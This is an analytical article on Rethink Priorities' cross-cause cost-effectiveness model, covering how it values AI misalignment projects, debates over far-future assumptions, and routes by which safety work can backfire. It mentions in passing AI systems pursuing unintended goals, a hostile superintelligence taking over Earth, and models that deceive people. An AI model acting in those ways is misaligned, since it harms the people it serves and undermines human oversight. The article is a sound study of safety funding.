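The submodels share a unit, but some follow the effects of spending further than others. By default, the CCM counts the benefits of preventing extinction for about 1,000 years, but for health programmes it counts only the DALYs that a GiveWell-style estimate would include. One commenter wanted the tool to include longer-term effects of health spending, citing a finding that $1 in cash transfers produces $2.50 of extra output in the surrounding community. Shiller replied that the results would then depend even more on which side effects the modellers chose to include. Grilo thought the omission made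 the tool much less useful for comparing existential risk with health, at least for donors who care most about the long term.

### One simulated run

The largest AI project in the CCM is the "AI Misalignment Megaproject", a programme to stop AI systems from pursuing goals that their makers did not intend. Its budget starts at $8 billion. Users who recorded the defaults gave different upper ends, $20 billion and $28 billion. A single run goes roughly as follows, with made-up draws for the inputs that are ranges:

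1. Draw the inputs. In this run the project costs $12 billion and, if it works, lowers the chance of extinction by one percentage point. Other draws set the yearly risk of extinction in later periods.
2. Decide whether the project has any effect. There is a 97.3% chance that it has none, in which case the run records a zero.
3. Decide whether the effect is good or bad. It is good 70% of the time.
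4. Decide whether the effect changes what happens. Usually humanity would have survived anyway, or the catastrophe happens in spite of the project. Both cases record a zero.
5. Count the life-years up to the year 3023. If the project prevented an extinction and 8 billion people then live on Earth for another 950 years, it gains 7.6 trillion life-years, or about 630,000 DALYs per $1,000. If it caused an extinction, the run records a loss instead.

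The CCM does this 150,000 times and averages the results. One user found that the megaproject did nothing in more than 99.6% of runs.

The chance of a good effect is 2.7% × 70% = 1.9%, which is lower than the 3% chance of success that critics often quoted for the second step.

### Percentage points or a share of the risk

NunoSempere calculated that the megaproject's default settings implied about a 0.6% reduction in existential risk over the next century. This could mean 0.6 percentage points or 0.6% of the existing risk, and Rethink Priorities described its input both ways. Shiller's post defined effectiveness as a proportional reduction in yearly risk, while the tool's text, which Grilo quoted, described a successful project as reducing "absolute existential risk by a factor between 0.001 and 0.05".

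The results fit a reduction in percentage points better than a relative reduction. If 8 billion people are at stake for 1,000 years and the project costs $14 billion, a reduction of 0.6 percentage points averts about 3,400 DALYs per $1,000, before any deduction for runs in which the project does harm. A reduction of 0.6% of a 10% risk averts 340. Grilo reported 1,611 in the same discussion.

The range of 0.001 to 0.05 leads to a much smaller reduction. If it applies to the megaproject and is the 90% range of a lognormal distribution, the mean is 1.4%. Out of 150,000 draws, the project then has some effect in about 4,050, has a good effect in 2,835, and prevents extinction in about 40. The average reduction is 0.027 percentage points, which gives about 150 DALYs per $1,000, close to the 154 that another user of the tool recorded. Treating the 1.4% as an absolute reduction again fits the recorded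 result, since a 1.4% cut in a 10% risk would give only about 15.

The two users therefore seem to have run the megaproject with different settings. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference in their results, because an average based on about 40 draws is uncertain by some tens of percent, far less than a factor of ten. The team had told commenters that it would probably update some of its template projects soon.

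### The default results

Grilo listed the default results for every project in the tool. These are some of them:

| Project | DALYs averted per $1,000 |
|---|---|
| Small project against AI misuse | 269,000 |
| Small nuclear safety project | 48,000 |
| Small biorisk project | 8,915 |
| Small AI misalignment project | 1,718 |
| AI misalignment megaproject | 1,611 |
| Small project against natural disasters | 1,558 |
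| Cage-free campaign for hens | 714 |
| Programme that just meets GiveWell's bar | 21 |
| Cash transfers | 2 |

Grilo warned that the figures for existential risk changed from run to run and showed only the right order of magnitude.

On these numbers, the megaproject is 77 times as cost-effective as a programme at GiveWell's bar and about twice as cost-effective as the hen campaign. The user who got 154 for the megaproject got almost the same results as Grilo for the hen campaign (719) and for GiveWell's bar (21). On that user's numbers, the megaproject is still about seven times as cost-effective as a programme at GiveWell's bar, but less than a quarter as cost-effective as the hen campaign.

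The early tool also had some plain errors. It gave cash transfers a median cost of $1.54 per DALY, although 90% of the draws were between $406 and $889. The 1.54 was actually the median number of DALYs averted per $1,000. The team decided to stop showing cost per DALY, which had caused confusion.

### Why the average changes sign

Forty relevant draws give a usable average if the CCM counts life-years only up to 3023, but they are far too few if the user extends the count beyond that date. The CCM then assumes that people settle other star systems at a constant speed in every direction, so the population grows with the cube of time and the total number of life-years with the fourth power. A future ten times as long contains about 10,000 times as many life-years, so a single draw with a very long future can add more to the average than all the others combined.

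The average is enormous, and it is positive if the project prevents extinction in that draw and negative if it causes extinction. Grilo suspected that the sign changed because the model divided by numbers close to zero, which had been the only cause in Grilo's own simulations. Shiller said the cause was population growth. He explained that if a project backfires in a quarter of the cases where it matters, about a quarter of all runs of 150,000 draws will have a negative average.

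Small projects also prevent extinction in too few draws. The small misalignment project lowers the risk by between 0.000001 and 0.000055, so even if it always succeeded, it would prevent extinction in only about two of 150,000 draws. Another commenter, Dan Keys, guessed that a typical project has a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing extinction. If so, about 22% of runs would have no draws in which the project prevented extinction.

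A user named OscarD encountered this without knowing the cause. He set humanity to spread at 90% of the speed of light for 100 million years, with almost no risk of extinction in the last period, but the small biorisk project still never scored much above 1,000 DALYs per $1,000. Shiller thought that the runs contained smaller catastrophes but no extinctions, so the calculation left out the long future. When Shiller raised the probability of extinction, the results became very large.

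Rethink Priorities planned an update that would let users run the billions of draws needed for the average to stabilize. If the project matters in 1 of every 100,000 draws, as Keys guessed, 15 billion draws would include about 150,000 in which it matters.

Keys also suggested a method that needs less computation. The modeller can calculate the chance that the project prevents extinction separately, use all 150,000 draws to estimate the value of preventing it, and multiply the two. This avoids using draws on runs where the project doesn't prevent extinction. It makes the average more precise, but the estimate will still be bad if the input ranges are badly chosen.

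### Whether the model needs simulation

OscarD asked why the CCM used random draws. If cost-effectiveness is essentially a product of several uncertain quantities, a formula or numerical integration should give the exact distribution, probably faster. Dickens's 2016 spreadsheet worked this way.

Shiller answered that simulation is flexible, whereas a direct calculation "will work until it doesn't". The team expected the model to keep changing. He thought two parts would be especially hard to solve directly: how long humanity lasts when the yearly risk varies between periods, and the distinction between extinction and lesser catastrophes. OscarD still suspected that a direct solution would be easier than Shiller thought, because the risk is constant within each period.

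Dickens then explained that he had thought of the same idea while working on the CCM, but the team did not have the capacity to do it well. After the launch, he wrote the code in his spare time as an extension of Squigglepy, Peter Wildeford's software library, which the CCM uses for its draws. The formulas were fairly easy, but numerical integration was much harder because code that accepts any distribution a user might enter has to handle many special cases. His version passed a wide range of tests, but he had not tried to run the CCM on it. Much of the CCM's code relies on every distribution being a list of random draws, and rewriting it would have taken a long time.

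The team was also working on calculating some parts of the model directly. For a donor who only wants the average, this would remove the sampling problem. Direct calculation can also give the whole spread of outcomes, but it takes more work.

### Independent inputs

Rethink Priorities worried most about the assumption that the inputs are independent, which direct calculation would not fix. The team gave several examples where this assumption is probably wrong. For instance, how fast humanity spreads through space may be related to its risk of extinction in the far future, and the number of farmed shrimp may be related to the share that a campaign can reach.

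In the team's most striking example, a project's expected value could become negative if its chance of backfiring was linked to how fast humanity might settle space. Suppose that half of all possible futures have slow settlement and are worth 1, while the other half have fast settlement and are worth 1,000. When a project makes a difference, it prevents extinction 70% of the time and causes it 30% of the time. If the chance of backfiring is unrelated to the speed of settlement, the project's average value is (0.7 − 0.3) × 500.5 ≈ 200. If the project instead backfires 60% of the time in the fast futures and never in the slow ones, it still backfires 30% of the time overall, but its average value is about −100.

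The team had no particular reason to believe in this link. It argued that independent draws may be the best available option until someone proposes a specific correlation, but that users should hesitate to accept the results casually.

The results of two AI projects both depend on how dangerous AI is, but the CCM samples that danger separately for each one. A user can therefore compare the projects' overall results but not their results in the same simulated world. A commenter who pointed this out thought it probably makes the tool understate the certainty that one project is better than another.

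### Bounds and missing parts

The choice of ranges is another weak point, because people who know almost nothing about a quantity have no good way to decide where its range should end. The team warned that replacing this ignorance with a somewhat arbitrary distribution can give false confidence.

The model's results are highly sensitive to the ends of its input ranges. If the small misalignment project's reduction in risk follows a lognormal distribution with a 90% range of 0.000001 to 0.000055, raising only the upper end tenfold makes the mean about nine times as high. Rethink Priorities was surprised to find the same sensitivity in its less speculative projects. Some results were too rare and extreme to fit on the tool's charts but accounted for a large part of the expected value.

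The CCM also has no way to express doubt about its own structure. If the team left out something that lowers the value of a project, every draw is too optimistic, and the spread of the results is too narrow. Some omissions are known:

- The CCM covers extinction and lesser catastrophes, but no outcomes that are as bad as extinction while people survive, such as a permanent dictatorship run with the help of AI.
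- It ignores projects that try to make the future better rather than longer, for example by improving institutions.
- It cannot represent a project that lowers risk now and raises it later. Shiller gave a pause in AI development as a possible case.
- It has no direct way to represent a lasting reduction in risk. A commenter suggested that safety work might lead to a superintelligent AI that keeps humanity safe for good. Shiller proposed setting the risk very low after the next century and treating the project as a small boost to the chance of getting there.

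Most of these omissions probably make AI safety look worse than it would in a fuller model, but the third could make some projects look better.

### The dispute over the defaults

NunoSempere thought the defaults were too pessimistic about AI safety because they gave the small project too small an effect and gave spending of $8 billion or more only a 3% chance of success. Shiller replied that money often cannot solve such problems. If the technical problems are very hard, no amount may be enough, and if they are easy, someone will probably solve them without the donation. Even for problems of intermediate difficulty, persuading companies and governments to adopt a solution could be extremely difficult. Who spent the money would also matter, since a billionaire with no connection to the field would find it harder to hire experts than an insider or the US government would.

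Shiller conceded part of the point. He wrote that a few billion dollars would probably change things significantly, so the chance of having some effect should perhaps be higher, and the chance that the effect is good should be lower. Another commenter, Michael St Jules, noticed that the megaproject was more likely than the small project to have no effect in the model, which seemed backwards. The team also agreed with this.

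Other estimates partly support NunoSempere's complaint. At $14 billion, a reduction of 0.6 percentage points costs about $230 million per basis point, close to the middle of the range in Denkenberger and colleagues' food paper but almost nine times NunoSempere's own median for technical research. A reduction of 0.027 percentage points costs $5.2 billion per basis point, far higher than either. Both costs fall within the range that Clatterbuck, a philosopher on the Rethink Priorities team, gave in her 2024 talk, but that range is so wide that it rules out very little. She said that surveyed researchers typically expect an effective project to remove between 0.1 and 10 basis points per billion dollars, which is $100 million to $10 billion per basis point.

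Grilo objected to the ranking because the natural disaster project scored 1,558, nearly the same as the two misalignment projects, although the chance that a natural disaster causes human extinction is arguably tiny and 80,000 Hours listed technical AI safety research as its top career path. Grilo therefore wanted to put very little trust in the defaults. Shiller saw nothing obviously wrong with the result, because over 1,000 years much of the value of preventing natural disasters comes from disasters that kill many people without threatening the species. He supposed that 80,000 Hours was considering a longer period.

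His reply explains why the natural disaster project scores well, but not why the misalignment projects score no better. The misalignment projects' scores come mainly from the team's guesses about how much risk those projects remove. Even more oddly, the small project against AI misuse scores more than 150 times as high as the small misalignment project. Both use the same submodel, so the gap comes from the inputs, and perhaps partly from chance.

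The team was divided over the cutoff and chose 1,000 years as a compromise. St Jules called it far too short for donors who care about the whole future, and several times too long for those who mainly want to protect people alive today and their near descendants. Another commenter thought the defaults undervalued the long-term future by a factor of more than 10<sup>20</sup>.

Shiller told Grilo that people should put "very little trust" in the defaults. Rethink Priorities had set out to provide fairly authoritative numbers, but its staff could not agree on them, so the defaults became team members' best guesses, made without a consistent method. Clatterbuck described the tool as a way of "structuring uncertainty" and finding the assumptions that most need further research.

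One commenter, calebp, objected that many users would keep the defaults anyway, including some of the people Rethink Priorities most wanted to influence, and suggested commissioning values from researchers who could explain them. Shiller called this a fair criticism and thought the best solution might be to let users switch between several sets of defaults that reflect what different people believe. By then some organisations had looked closely at the CCM and discussed its results with the team, but Shiller could not disclose details.

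## Why assumptions about the far future decide the result

Rethink Priorities found that when the 2023 cross-cause model is extended past its default cutoff of 3023, the value of preventing extinction depends mostly on how long humanity lasts and how fast it spreads through space. Nobody can measure either of these inputs. Other inputs, such as the value of an individual life, make little difference.

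### If every century is equally dangerous

A long future does not by itself make it valuable to reduce risk now. The philosopher David Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, showed this with a simple model that he took from Toby Ord. Every century of human life is worth *v*, and every century carries the same risk *r* of extinction. The expected value of the future is then

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)<sup>2</sup> + … = *v*(1 − *r*) / *r*

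At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries of human life. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Suppose that a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by *f* × *r*. Survival is worth this century's *v* plus the expected value of everything afterwards, which adds up to *v* / *r*. The gain is therefore

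(*f* × *r*) × (*v* / *r*) = *f* × *v*

If the risk of extinction is the same every century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth adds a tenth of a century of expected human life, whether the risk is high or low. When the risk is 20%, the cut raises the chance of surviving this century by two percentage points, and survivors can expect five more centuries. When the risk is 0.1%, the cut raises that chance by only a hundredth of a percentage point, but survivors can expect 1,000 more centuries.

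Thorstad used this result to argue that reducing existential risk may not have astronomical value, though it can still have a lot. In a century, 8 billion people live 800 billion life-years. Gaining that many through the best global health programmes would cost $80 trillion at Thorstad's round figure of $100 per life-year, so removing 1% of the century's risk would be as good as spending $800 billion on global health. The working paper on strong longtermism assumed that $1 billion would avert 1% of AI catastrophes. If AI accounts for half of all extinction risk, that $1 billion would do 400 times as much good as the same amount spent on global health.

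Assuming constant risk lowers estimated cost-effectiveness far more for expensive projects that target small risks. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, recalculated a published estimate for a $250 billion biosecurity programme that would remove 1% of biological risk. One version of the original estimate was $18 to $50 per life-year. If total risk is 20% per century and the programme reduces risk only in this century, the cost rises to between $35,000 and $100,000 per life-year.

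### If the danger passes

The time of perils is the hypothesis that existential risk is high now and will fall to a very low level if humanity survives this period. If the risk falls to *r*<sub>later</sub> after this century, survival is worth *v* / *r*<sub>later</sub>, and the gain becomes

*f* × *v* × (*r* / *r*<sub>later</sub>)

The table shows the gain, in centuries of human life, from cutting this century's risk by a tenth. The risk is 20% per century while the danger lasts. If it falls to 0.01% per century after this one, the gain is 2,000 times as large as if it stayed at 20%.

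| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 1 century | 2 centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (never falls) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1% | 2 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 200 | 160 | 82 | 27 | 3 | 0.1 |

A long dangerous period removes the gain because humanity probably won't survive it. *High risk, low reward* compares humanity to a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only a weekend and a long life follows, precautions are very valuable. If it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

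The result also depends on how fast humanity expands into space. In a model by Christian Tarsney that Thorstad examined, a donor can spend $1 million on 10,000 quality-adjusted life years now or on a slightly higher chance that humanity survives the next thousand years. The model assumes that people then settle the stars at a tenth of the speed of light. Under that assumption, reducing risk is the better choice if the later risk of extinction is below 0.0135% a year.

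Thorstad thought settlers would spend about a thousand years filling each new planet before moving on, which would make expansion 20 times slower. The yearly risk then has to be below 0.00145%. Although the slower civilisation has reached about 8,000 times fewer stars at any given date, the threshold falls only about ninefold, because the total value depends even more steeply on how long humanity lasts. Tarsney's inputs also imply that the million dollars raises the chance of survival by only about 2 in 100 trillion, so a more effective project would win at higher risk.

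Humanity might not expand at all. Thorstad cited a projection in which fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born. Extinction would then mean the loss of about four times as many lives as there are people alive today. He acknowledged that such projections are uncertain, and that digital minds, if possible, could multiply much faster than humans.

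### Reasons to expect safety

Thorstad considered three arguments for the time of perils and found each too weak. The first is that humanity will become wiser, for example by acting as one. But some countries already contain more than 5% of the world's people, so he estimated that unity would make preventing extinction at most twenty times as important to them. The second is an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which richer societies spend more on safety. Thorstad objected that the model treats consumption as the source of risk, when the main dangers come from technology. The third is that settling other planets would protect humanity. Settlements would help against asteroids, but a hostile superintelligence that had taken over Earth could probably reach Mars.

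In a footnote, Thorstad set aside the argument most relevant to AI safety, which is that advanced AI could end the dangerous period by managing every other risk. Some commenters on the cross-cause model relied on a similar argument. One was highly confident that existential risk would be "basically zero" after 2050 or once technology matured. In these commenters' view, the length of the future depends largely on what happens with AI.

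Ord replied to Thorstad in the comments on the forum version of *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. He argued that even a small chance of the risk falling is enough to give humanity a long expected future. The nautilus family has survived for 500 million years, so very low levels of risk are possible. If humanity has even a 1 in 400 chance of lasting that long, its expected future is more than a million years.

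Ord suggested that a one-in-a-million chance of risk falling as low as one in a billion per year would be enough to make reducing risk astronomically valuable. If risk were certain to fall that low, the 10% cut in the table would be worth 200,000 centuries with a constant population. A one-in-a-million chance adds 0.2 centuries to the 0.1 that the cut is worth under constant risk, so the total is not astronomical. A 1% chance adds 2,000 centuries. Ord's best guess was much higher than one in a million, but the nautilus is weak evidence for that guess, since none of the dangers it survived came from its own technology.

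Ord accepted that if risk stays high, the value of reducing it falls from "overwhelming" to "large". He also thought Thorstad had missed a better objection, that most of the expected value comes from very unlikely futures. Another reply, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, noted that even a constant risk could be well below 0.1% a year, which would make the future longer.

### Twenty possible futures

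Muñoz Morán of Rethink Priorities tested more combinations in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, pairing four paths for extinction risk with five for the value of each future year. The table shows the gain from a project that cuts the risk by 0.01% of its level (not by 0.01 percentage points) for five years. One unit is a year of life for the world's 2023 population.

| Path of risk | Constant value | Linear growth | Quadratic | Cubic | Fast growth up to a cap |
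|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0005 | 0.003 | 0.025 | 0.34 | 180 |
| Time of perils | 0.009 | 0.9 | 182 | 54,600 | 8,620 |
| Two dangerous periods | 0.007 | 0.7 | 147 | 44,100 | 6,990 |
| Gradual decline | 0.0005 | 0.003 | 0.033 | 0.56 | 203 |

The smallest gain is worth about four hours of the world's life, and the largest is about 110 million times as large. Falling risk increases the gain far more when value grows rapidly. Assuming a time of perils, after which risk falls, raises the gain about 18-fold if value stays constant and about 160,000-fold if value grows cubically, which could represent the settlement of space.

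Even the smallest gain is about 3.4 million healthy life-years, which would cost roughly $340 million at $100 each. A project that achieved the cut for less than that would be more cost-effective than global health spending in all twenty scenarios.

All twenty results are finite, but a one-in-a-million chance of the largest gain is still worth 0.055 years, or 110 times the smallest gain. Rethink Priorities' *How bad would human extinction be?* is therefore too reassuring when it concludes from the finite results that a minuscule probability for one scenario won't overshadow the rest.

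The gains also depend on how long a project keeps risk down. In the time of perils, a cut in risk that lasts 50 years is worth about ten times as much as one that lasts five. Muñoz Morán doubted that many effects would last longer than 50 years, because politics and technology change, and someone else might eventually have done the same thing. For example, a law that limits computing power for AI might last only until the next election.

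David Bernard examined the time of perils in one study. *Rethink's CURVE Sequence*, an outside reader's summary, calls all the premises behind the time of perils controversial. In a related study, Bernard estimated from data how quickly uncertainty about an action's effects grows, and Rethink Priorities concluded that a Bayesian may give less weight to estimates about later years.

Under Holden Karnofsky's 2011 formula, the effect of uncertainty about the far future depends on how fast the error in the estimate grows. Suppose the error variance equals the prior variance at ten years and grows in proportion to time. An estimate then gets a weight of one half at ten years, one eleventh at 100 and about one hundredth at 1,000. But if value grows cubically, a year 1,000 years away holds 1,000 times as much value as a year 100 years away, which outweighs the ninefold loss of weight. If the error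 instead grows as fast as the predicted benefit, as in Karnofsky's treatment of Pascal's mugging, the distant benefits shrink to almost nothing.

### A factor of 10<sup>20</sup>

The longest argument in the comments on Rethink Priorities' post about the cross-cause model was over how large the future could be. One critic thought the model's defaults undervalued long-term work by a factor of more than 10<sup>20</sup>, mostly because they counted only biological humans on Earth. The critic thought a civilisation that survives the time of perils would gain the equivalent of 10<sup>70</sup> happy human lives. Derek Shiller agreed that the model underestimated the far future, and replied that users could extend the horizon, set expansion close to the speed of light and put a quintillion minds around every star.

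Vasco Grilo answered that reaching 10<sup>70</sup> lives with today's population would require a risk of about 10<sup>−60</sup> per century. The critic was not persuaded, because even a fairly low probability of near-perfect safety leaves an expected value close to 10<sup>70</sup>.

Grilo then argued that people give similar probabilities to 10<sup>50</sup> and 10<sup>70</sup> lives only because they have no intuition for such large numbers. On a Pareto distribution with α = 1, the probability density at 10<sup>70</sup> is 10<sup>40</sup> times lower than at 10<sup>50</sup>. This comparison overstates his case, because the range from 10<sup>70</sup> to 10<sup>71</sup> is 10<sup>20</sup> times as wide as the range from 10<sup>50</sup> to 10<sup>51</sup>, so its total probability is only 10<sup>20</sup> times lower. Its outcomes are also 10<sup>20</sup> times as valuable, so the two ranges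 add the same amount to the expected value. The largest futures dominate the expected value if the tail is slightly fatter and add little to it if the tail is slightly thinner, and nobody has data on the sizes of futures that could settle which curve is right.

Later in the discussion, Grilo conceded that vast futures might be fairly likely and argued instead that donors can do very little to make them more likely. In *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective*, he reasoned that the measurable effects of global health work eventually fade to nothing, and he expected the effects of work to reduce extinction risk to fade too.

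But preventing extinction differs from most interventions because if humanity survives, it keeps whatever chance it had of a vast future. The effect fades only if humanity would soon have died out anyway or if something else would have taken its place. Grilo expected that AI descendants or another intelligent species would usually succeed humans, and guessed that only 1% of extinctions would permanently destroy the future's potential. Another commenter guessed about 10%. Even at 1%, the value of preventing extinction falls by a factor of 100, which is tiny compared with 10<sup>20</sup>. For AI safety, the harder question is whether a future controlled by AI would be worth as much as one controlled by people.

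### Long-run effects of saving lives

Grilo's other, stronger objection was that the cross-cause model leaves out the long-run effects of global health work. The critic accepted it and said these effects were the main reason the true ratio was not 10<sup>20</sup>.

Grilo cited an example from Carl Shulman in which somebody saved a drowning child 10,000 years ago, when about 7 million people were alive, and the child lived another 20 years. Shulman estimated that the extra person would have brought all later economic progress forward by 1/500,000 of a year. With 7 billion people alive at the end of the process, that adds 14,000 life-years, or 700 times the child's own 20.

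The same reasoning applies to malaria nets. At GiveWell's 243 lives per million dollars and 60 years per life, $1 million adds about 15,000 life-years. Divided among 8 billion people, those life-years would speed up progress by about a minute. By the working paper's figures, $1 million for AI safety reduces the chance of extinction by 1 in 100 million. If the future would last a million years, that reduction is worth 0.01 years of it, or about 88 hours.

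A larger future population multiplies the benefits of AI safety and global health equally, so it cancels out of the ratio between them. That ratio is roughly 5,000 for a future of a million years and 5 million for a future of a billion years. Counting the long-run effects of global health therefore removes most of the factor of 10<sup>20</sup>, but the benefit of AI safety is still far larger if the future is long.

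The estimate of a minute probably overstates the benefit of nets. It assumes that each child saved adds as much to the world's progress as the average person, and that faster progress doesn't also bring disasters forward. Another commenter thought the speed-up was negligible and might even increase risk. Grilo did not know whether GiveWell's charities raise or lower the risk of extinction. He thought there was about a 90% chance that the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on existential risk, is less than 10<sup>10</sup> times as cost-effective as those charities, ignoring the direction of the effect.

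### Counting only the next few generations

Laura Duffy of Rethink Priorities avoided these problems by counting only the next 120 to 180 years and assuming a population about the size of today's. According to Clatterbuck's summary of her results, projects that remove less than about 1.5 basis points of existential risk per billion dollars are roughly as cost-effective as the Against Malaria Foundation. Projects that remove much more are 10 to 50 times as cost-effective as the foundation, and even very implausible assumptions raise this only to about 100 times. Cage-free campaigns for hens did at least as well as work on existential risk in every plausible scenario, if one accepts Rethink Priorities' estimates of animals' capacity for welfare.

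The 1.5 basis points seem to be the risk reduction from a project that works. In one of Duffy's scenarios, a project has a 20% chance of having any effect, and a 55% chance that the effect is good if it has one. The expected reduction is then at most 0.17 basis points, and less after subtracting possible harm. If 8 billion people are alive for the next 150 years and global health costs $100 per life-year, AI safety and global health break even at about 0.08 basis points.

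The next table compares spending the same $100 on AI safety and on global health, under four estimates of how much risk $1 billion removes. The comparison assumes that people now alive would lose 40 years of life each. A value above 1 favours AI safety.

| Estimate | Basis points per $1 billion | People now alive | Next 150 years | Next 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong longtermism working paper | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 8 |
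| Cross-cause model, less favourable megaproject result | 0.19 | 0.6 | 2.3 | 15 |
| Denkenberger and colleagues' AI submodel, middle of range | 4.5 | 15 | 55 | 360 |
| NunoSempere's mean for technical research | 136 | 440 | 1,600 | 11,000 |

These figures assume that a catastrophe comes soon and kills everyone. Otherwise the multiples for people now alive are lower.

For a donor who counts only people now alive, AI safety beats global health if removing a basis point of risk costs less than about $3.2 billion. If the donor counts the next 150 years, the limit is $12 billion. The first two estimates in the table imply costs of $10 billion and $5.2 billion. At those costs, global health is better for people now alive, and AI safety is better by a small margin over 150 years. Under the other two estimates, AI safety is better in both cases, but its lead depends on how much risk the money removes,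 which is as hard to check as the length of the future.

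## How models include the chance of doing harm

All four estimates in that comparison assume that money spent on AI safety lowers the risk. Some projects may raise it, and a long future would multiply the damage just as it would multiply the benefit. Rethink Priorities allowed for this in its cross-cause model (CCM).

### The break-even point

The CCM's AI megaproject, as before, has a 97.3% chance of no effect and otherwise does good 70% of the time. One user recorded that when it does harm, the harm is 30% as large as the benefit. The net effect, as a share of the full benefit of a project that is certain to work, is

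2.7% × (70% − 30% × 0.3) ≈ 1.65%

Without the chance of harm, the project's net effect would be 1.89% of its full benefit, so the default harm removes about an eighth of its value. The small misalignment project has a 96.4% chance of no effect. If the odds that an effect is good rather than harmful are the same as for the first project, its net effect is 2.2% of its full benefit.

Benefit and harm cancel out when the harm is 70/30 times as large as the benefit. The chance of no effect moves the total closer to zero but can't change its sign. The table shows the megaproject's net effect under other assumptions.

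| Size of harm relative to benefit | 50% chance that an effect is good | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.95% | 1.65% | 2.35% |
| 1 | 0% | 1.08% | 2.16% |
| 7/3 | −1.8% | 0% | 1.8% |
| 5 | −5.4% | −2.2% | 1.08% |

Near the break-even point, it is very valuable to find out which projects would backfire. With the default inputs, a donor who could identify and avoid them would raise the net effect only from 1.65% to 1.89%. If the harm were twice as large as the benefit, the same knowledge would raise it from 0.27% to 1.89%, a factor of seven. (Decision rules that give harm extra weight turn negative sooner.)

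Some of the 97.3% of cases that the CCM counts as "no effect" may also involve harm. In a 2026 forum discussion, one commenter argued that AI safety work rarely ends up neutral, because even worthless research takes attention away from better work. If each "no effect" case did harm 1.7% as large as the full benefit, the megaproject's net effect would fall to zero.

The project's expected value could also become negative if the project is more likely to backfire in more valuable futures. The earlier example of this assumed that harm and benefit were equally large. The CCM assumes a smaller harm, so the link has to be stronger, and the project must backfire more than 77% of the time in the most valuable futures. Suppose that a quarter of possible futures are worth 1,000 and the rest are worth 1, and that the project backfires 90% of the time in the valuable futures and 10% of the time in the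 others. It still backfires 30% of the time overall. But when it has an effect, its average value is about −42, compared with 153 if the chance of backfiring were the same in every future.

### Five routes to harm

The CCM combines every kind of harm in one probability and one size. Separating them shows which part of a model each would change.

| Route | How it raises risk | Input it changes |
|---|---|---|
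| Capabilities spillover | Safety research also makes AI more powerful | Time, and so the number of safety researchers, before dangerous AI arrives |
| Faster commercial use | Better-behaved products attract customers and investors | The same, through spending on AI |
| Crowding out | Less useful safety work takes people and money from better work | Share of the risk that an extra researcher removes |
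| False reassurance | Good test results make developers or governments less careful | Probability of catastrophe |
| Policy that backfires | A measure provokes opposition or uses up support needed later | Chance that later policy succeeds |

There are few measurements of capabilities spillover. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) still lists as an open question how often work to reduce hallucination (a model making things up) also improves abilities that would help a model deceive people.

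The closest thing to a measurement is *Safetywashing* (2024), which found that scores on many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with both general capabilities and training compute across dozens of models. A co-author later put the share at about half. The correlation is good evidence for false reassurance, since a developer can present an ordinary capability gain as progress on safety. It is weaker evidence for spillover, because it doesn't show that safety research made the models more capable.

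Better data would have to come from AI companies, which don't keep the necessary records. According to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), Anthropic's estimate that about 6% of its research compute went to safety relies on rough labels for a single week.

Gan, an economist, also modelled how much it matters whether spillover exists, meaning whether safety research also advances capabilities. In the model, a regulator has to fix how a company divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers before knowing how safety research works. In the main case, this lack of knowledge raises the probability of catastrophe by up to 5.9 percentage points. Learning whether spillover exists would eliminate that increase, but learning whether safety research is unproductive would not reduce it.

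In Gan's model, the regulator does more safety research when that research also advances capabilities, because it then delays progress less and costs customers less. A donor who funds one project does not control the rest of the company, as the regulator does, and may only bring dangerous systems closer.

### Did past safety work speed up AI?

Most of the argument is about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on people's ratings. *What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026) gives a detailed version of the case against it. Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, says researchers at both companies developed RLHF for language models as alignment work, meaning work to make AI do what people intend. Some at OpenAI also built WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet, partly because they thought looking things up would make it more honest. Ngo understands that ChatGPT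 reused much of WebGPT's code, and a former team member called ChatGPT "WebGPT minus the Web". ChatGPT then brought billions of dollars into AI. At DeepMind, alignment researchers built a similar chatbot, Sparrow, which Ngo considers important for the later Gemini models.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, defended this work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that RLHF mattered little commercially at the time, because training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He also expected safety researchers to cause only a small part of progress in capabilities, because they were few and weren't trying to speed it up. A commenter disagreed and guessed that ChatGPT, mostly because of RLHF, had advanced capabilities as much as an extra $10 billion of investment would have. That is more than three times the total funding Denkenberger and colleagues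 expected AI safety to receive, although a dollar spent on capabilities may do less harm than a dollar spent on safety does good.

Ngo cited a test that compared a small model trained with RLHF to a model that had learned only from examples. People preferred the small model's answers, even though the other model had more than 100 times as many parameters. Another researcher pointed out that the small model had probably learned the tastes of the people who judged it. Ngo at first thought this made little difference but later accepted that it could greatly reduce the advantage.

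Christiano also argued that others would soon have developed RLHF anyway. In a cost-effectiveness model, this reduces both the harm and the benefit attributed to the safety researchers. If a company would have done the same work a year later, they deserve credit and blame for only one year of its effects. In the discussion of *The AI people have been right a lot*, a commenter similarly doubted that the AI safety movement had made much difference to interpretability research, since companies have their own reasons to do it.

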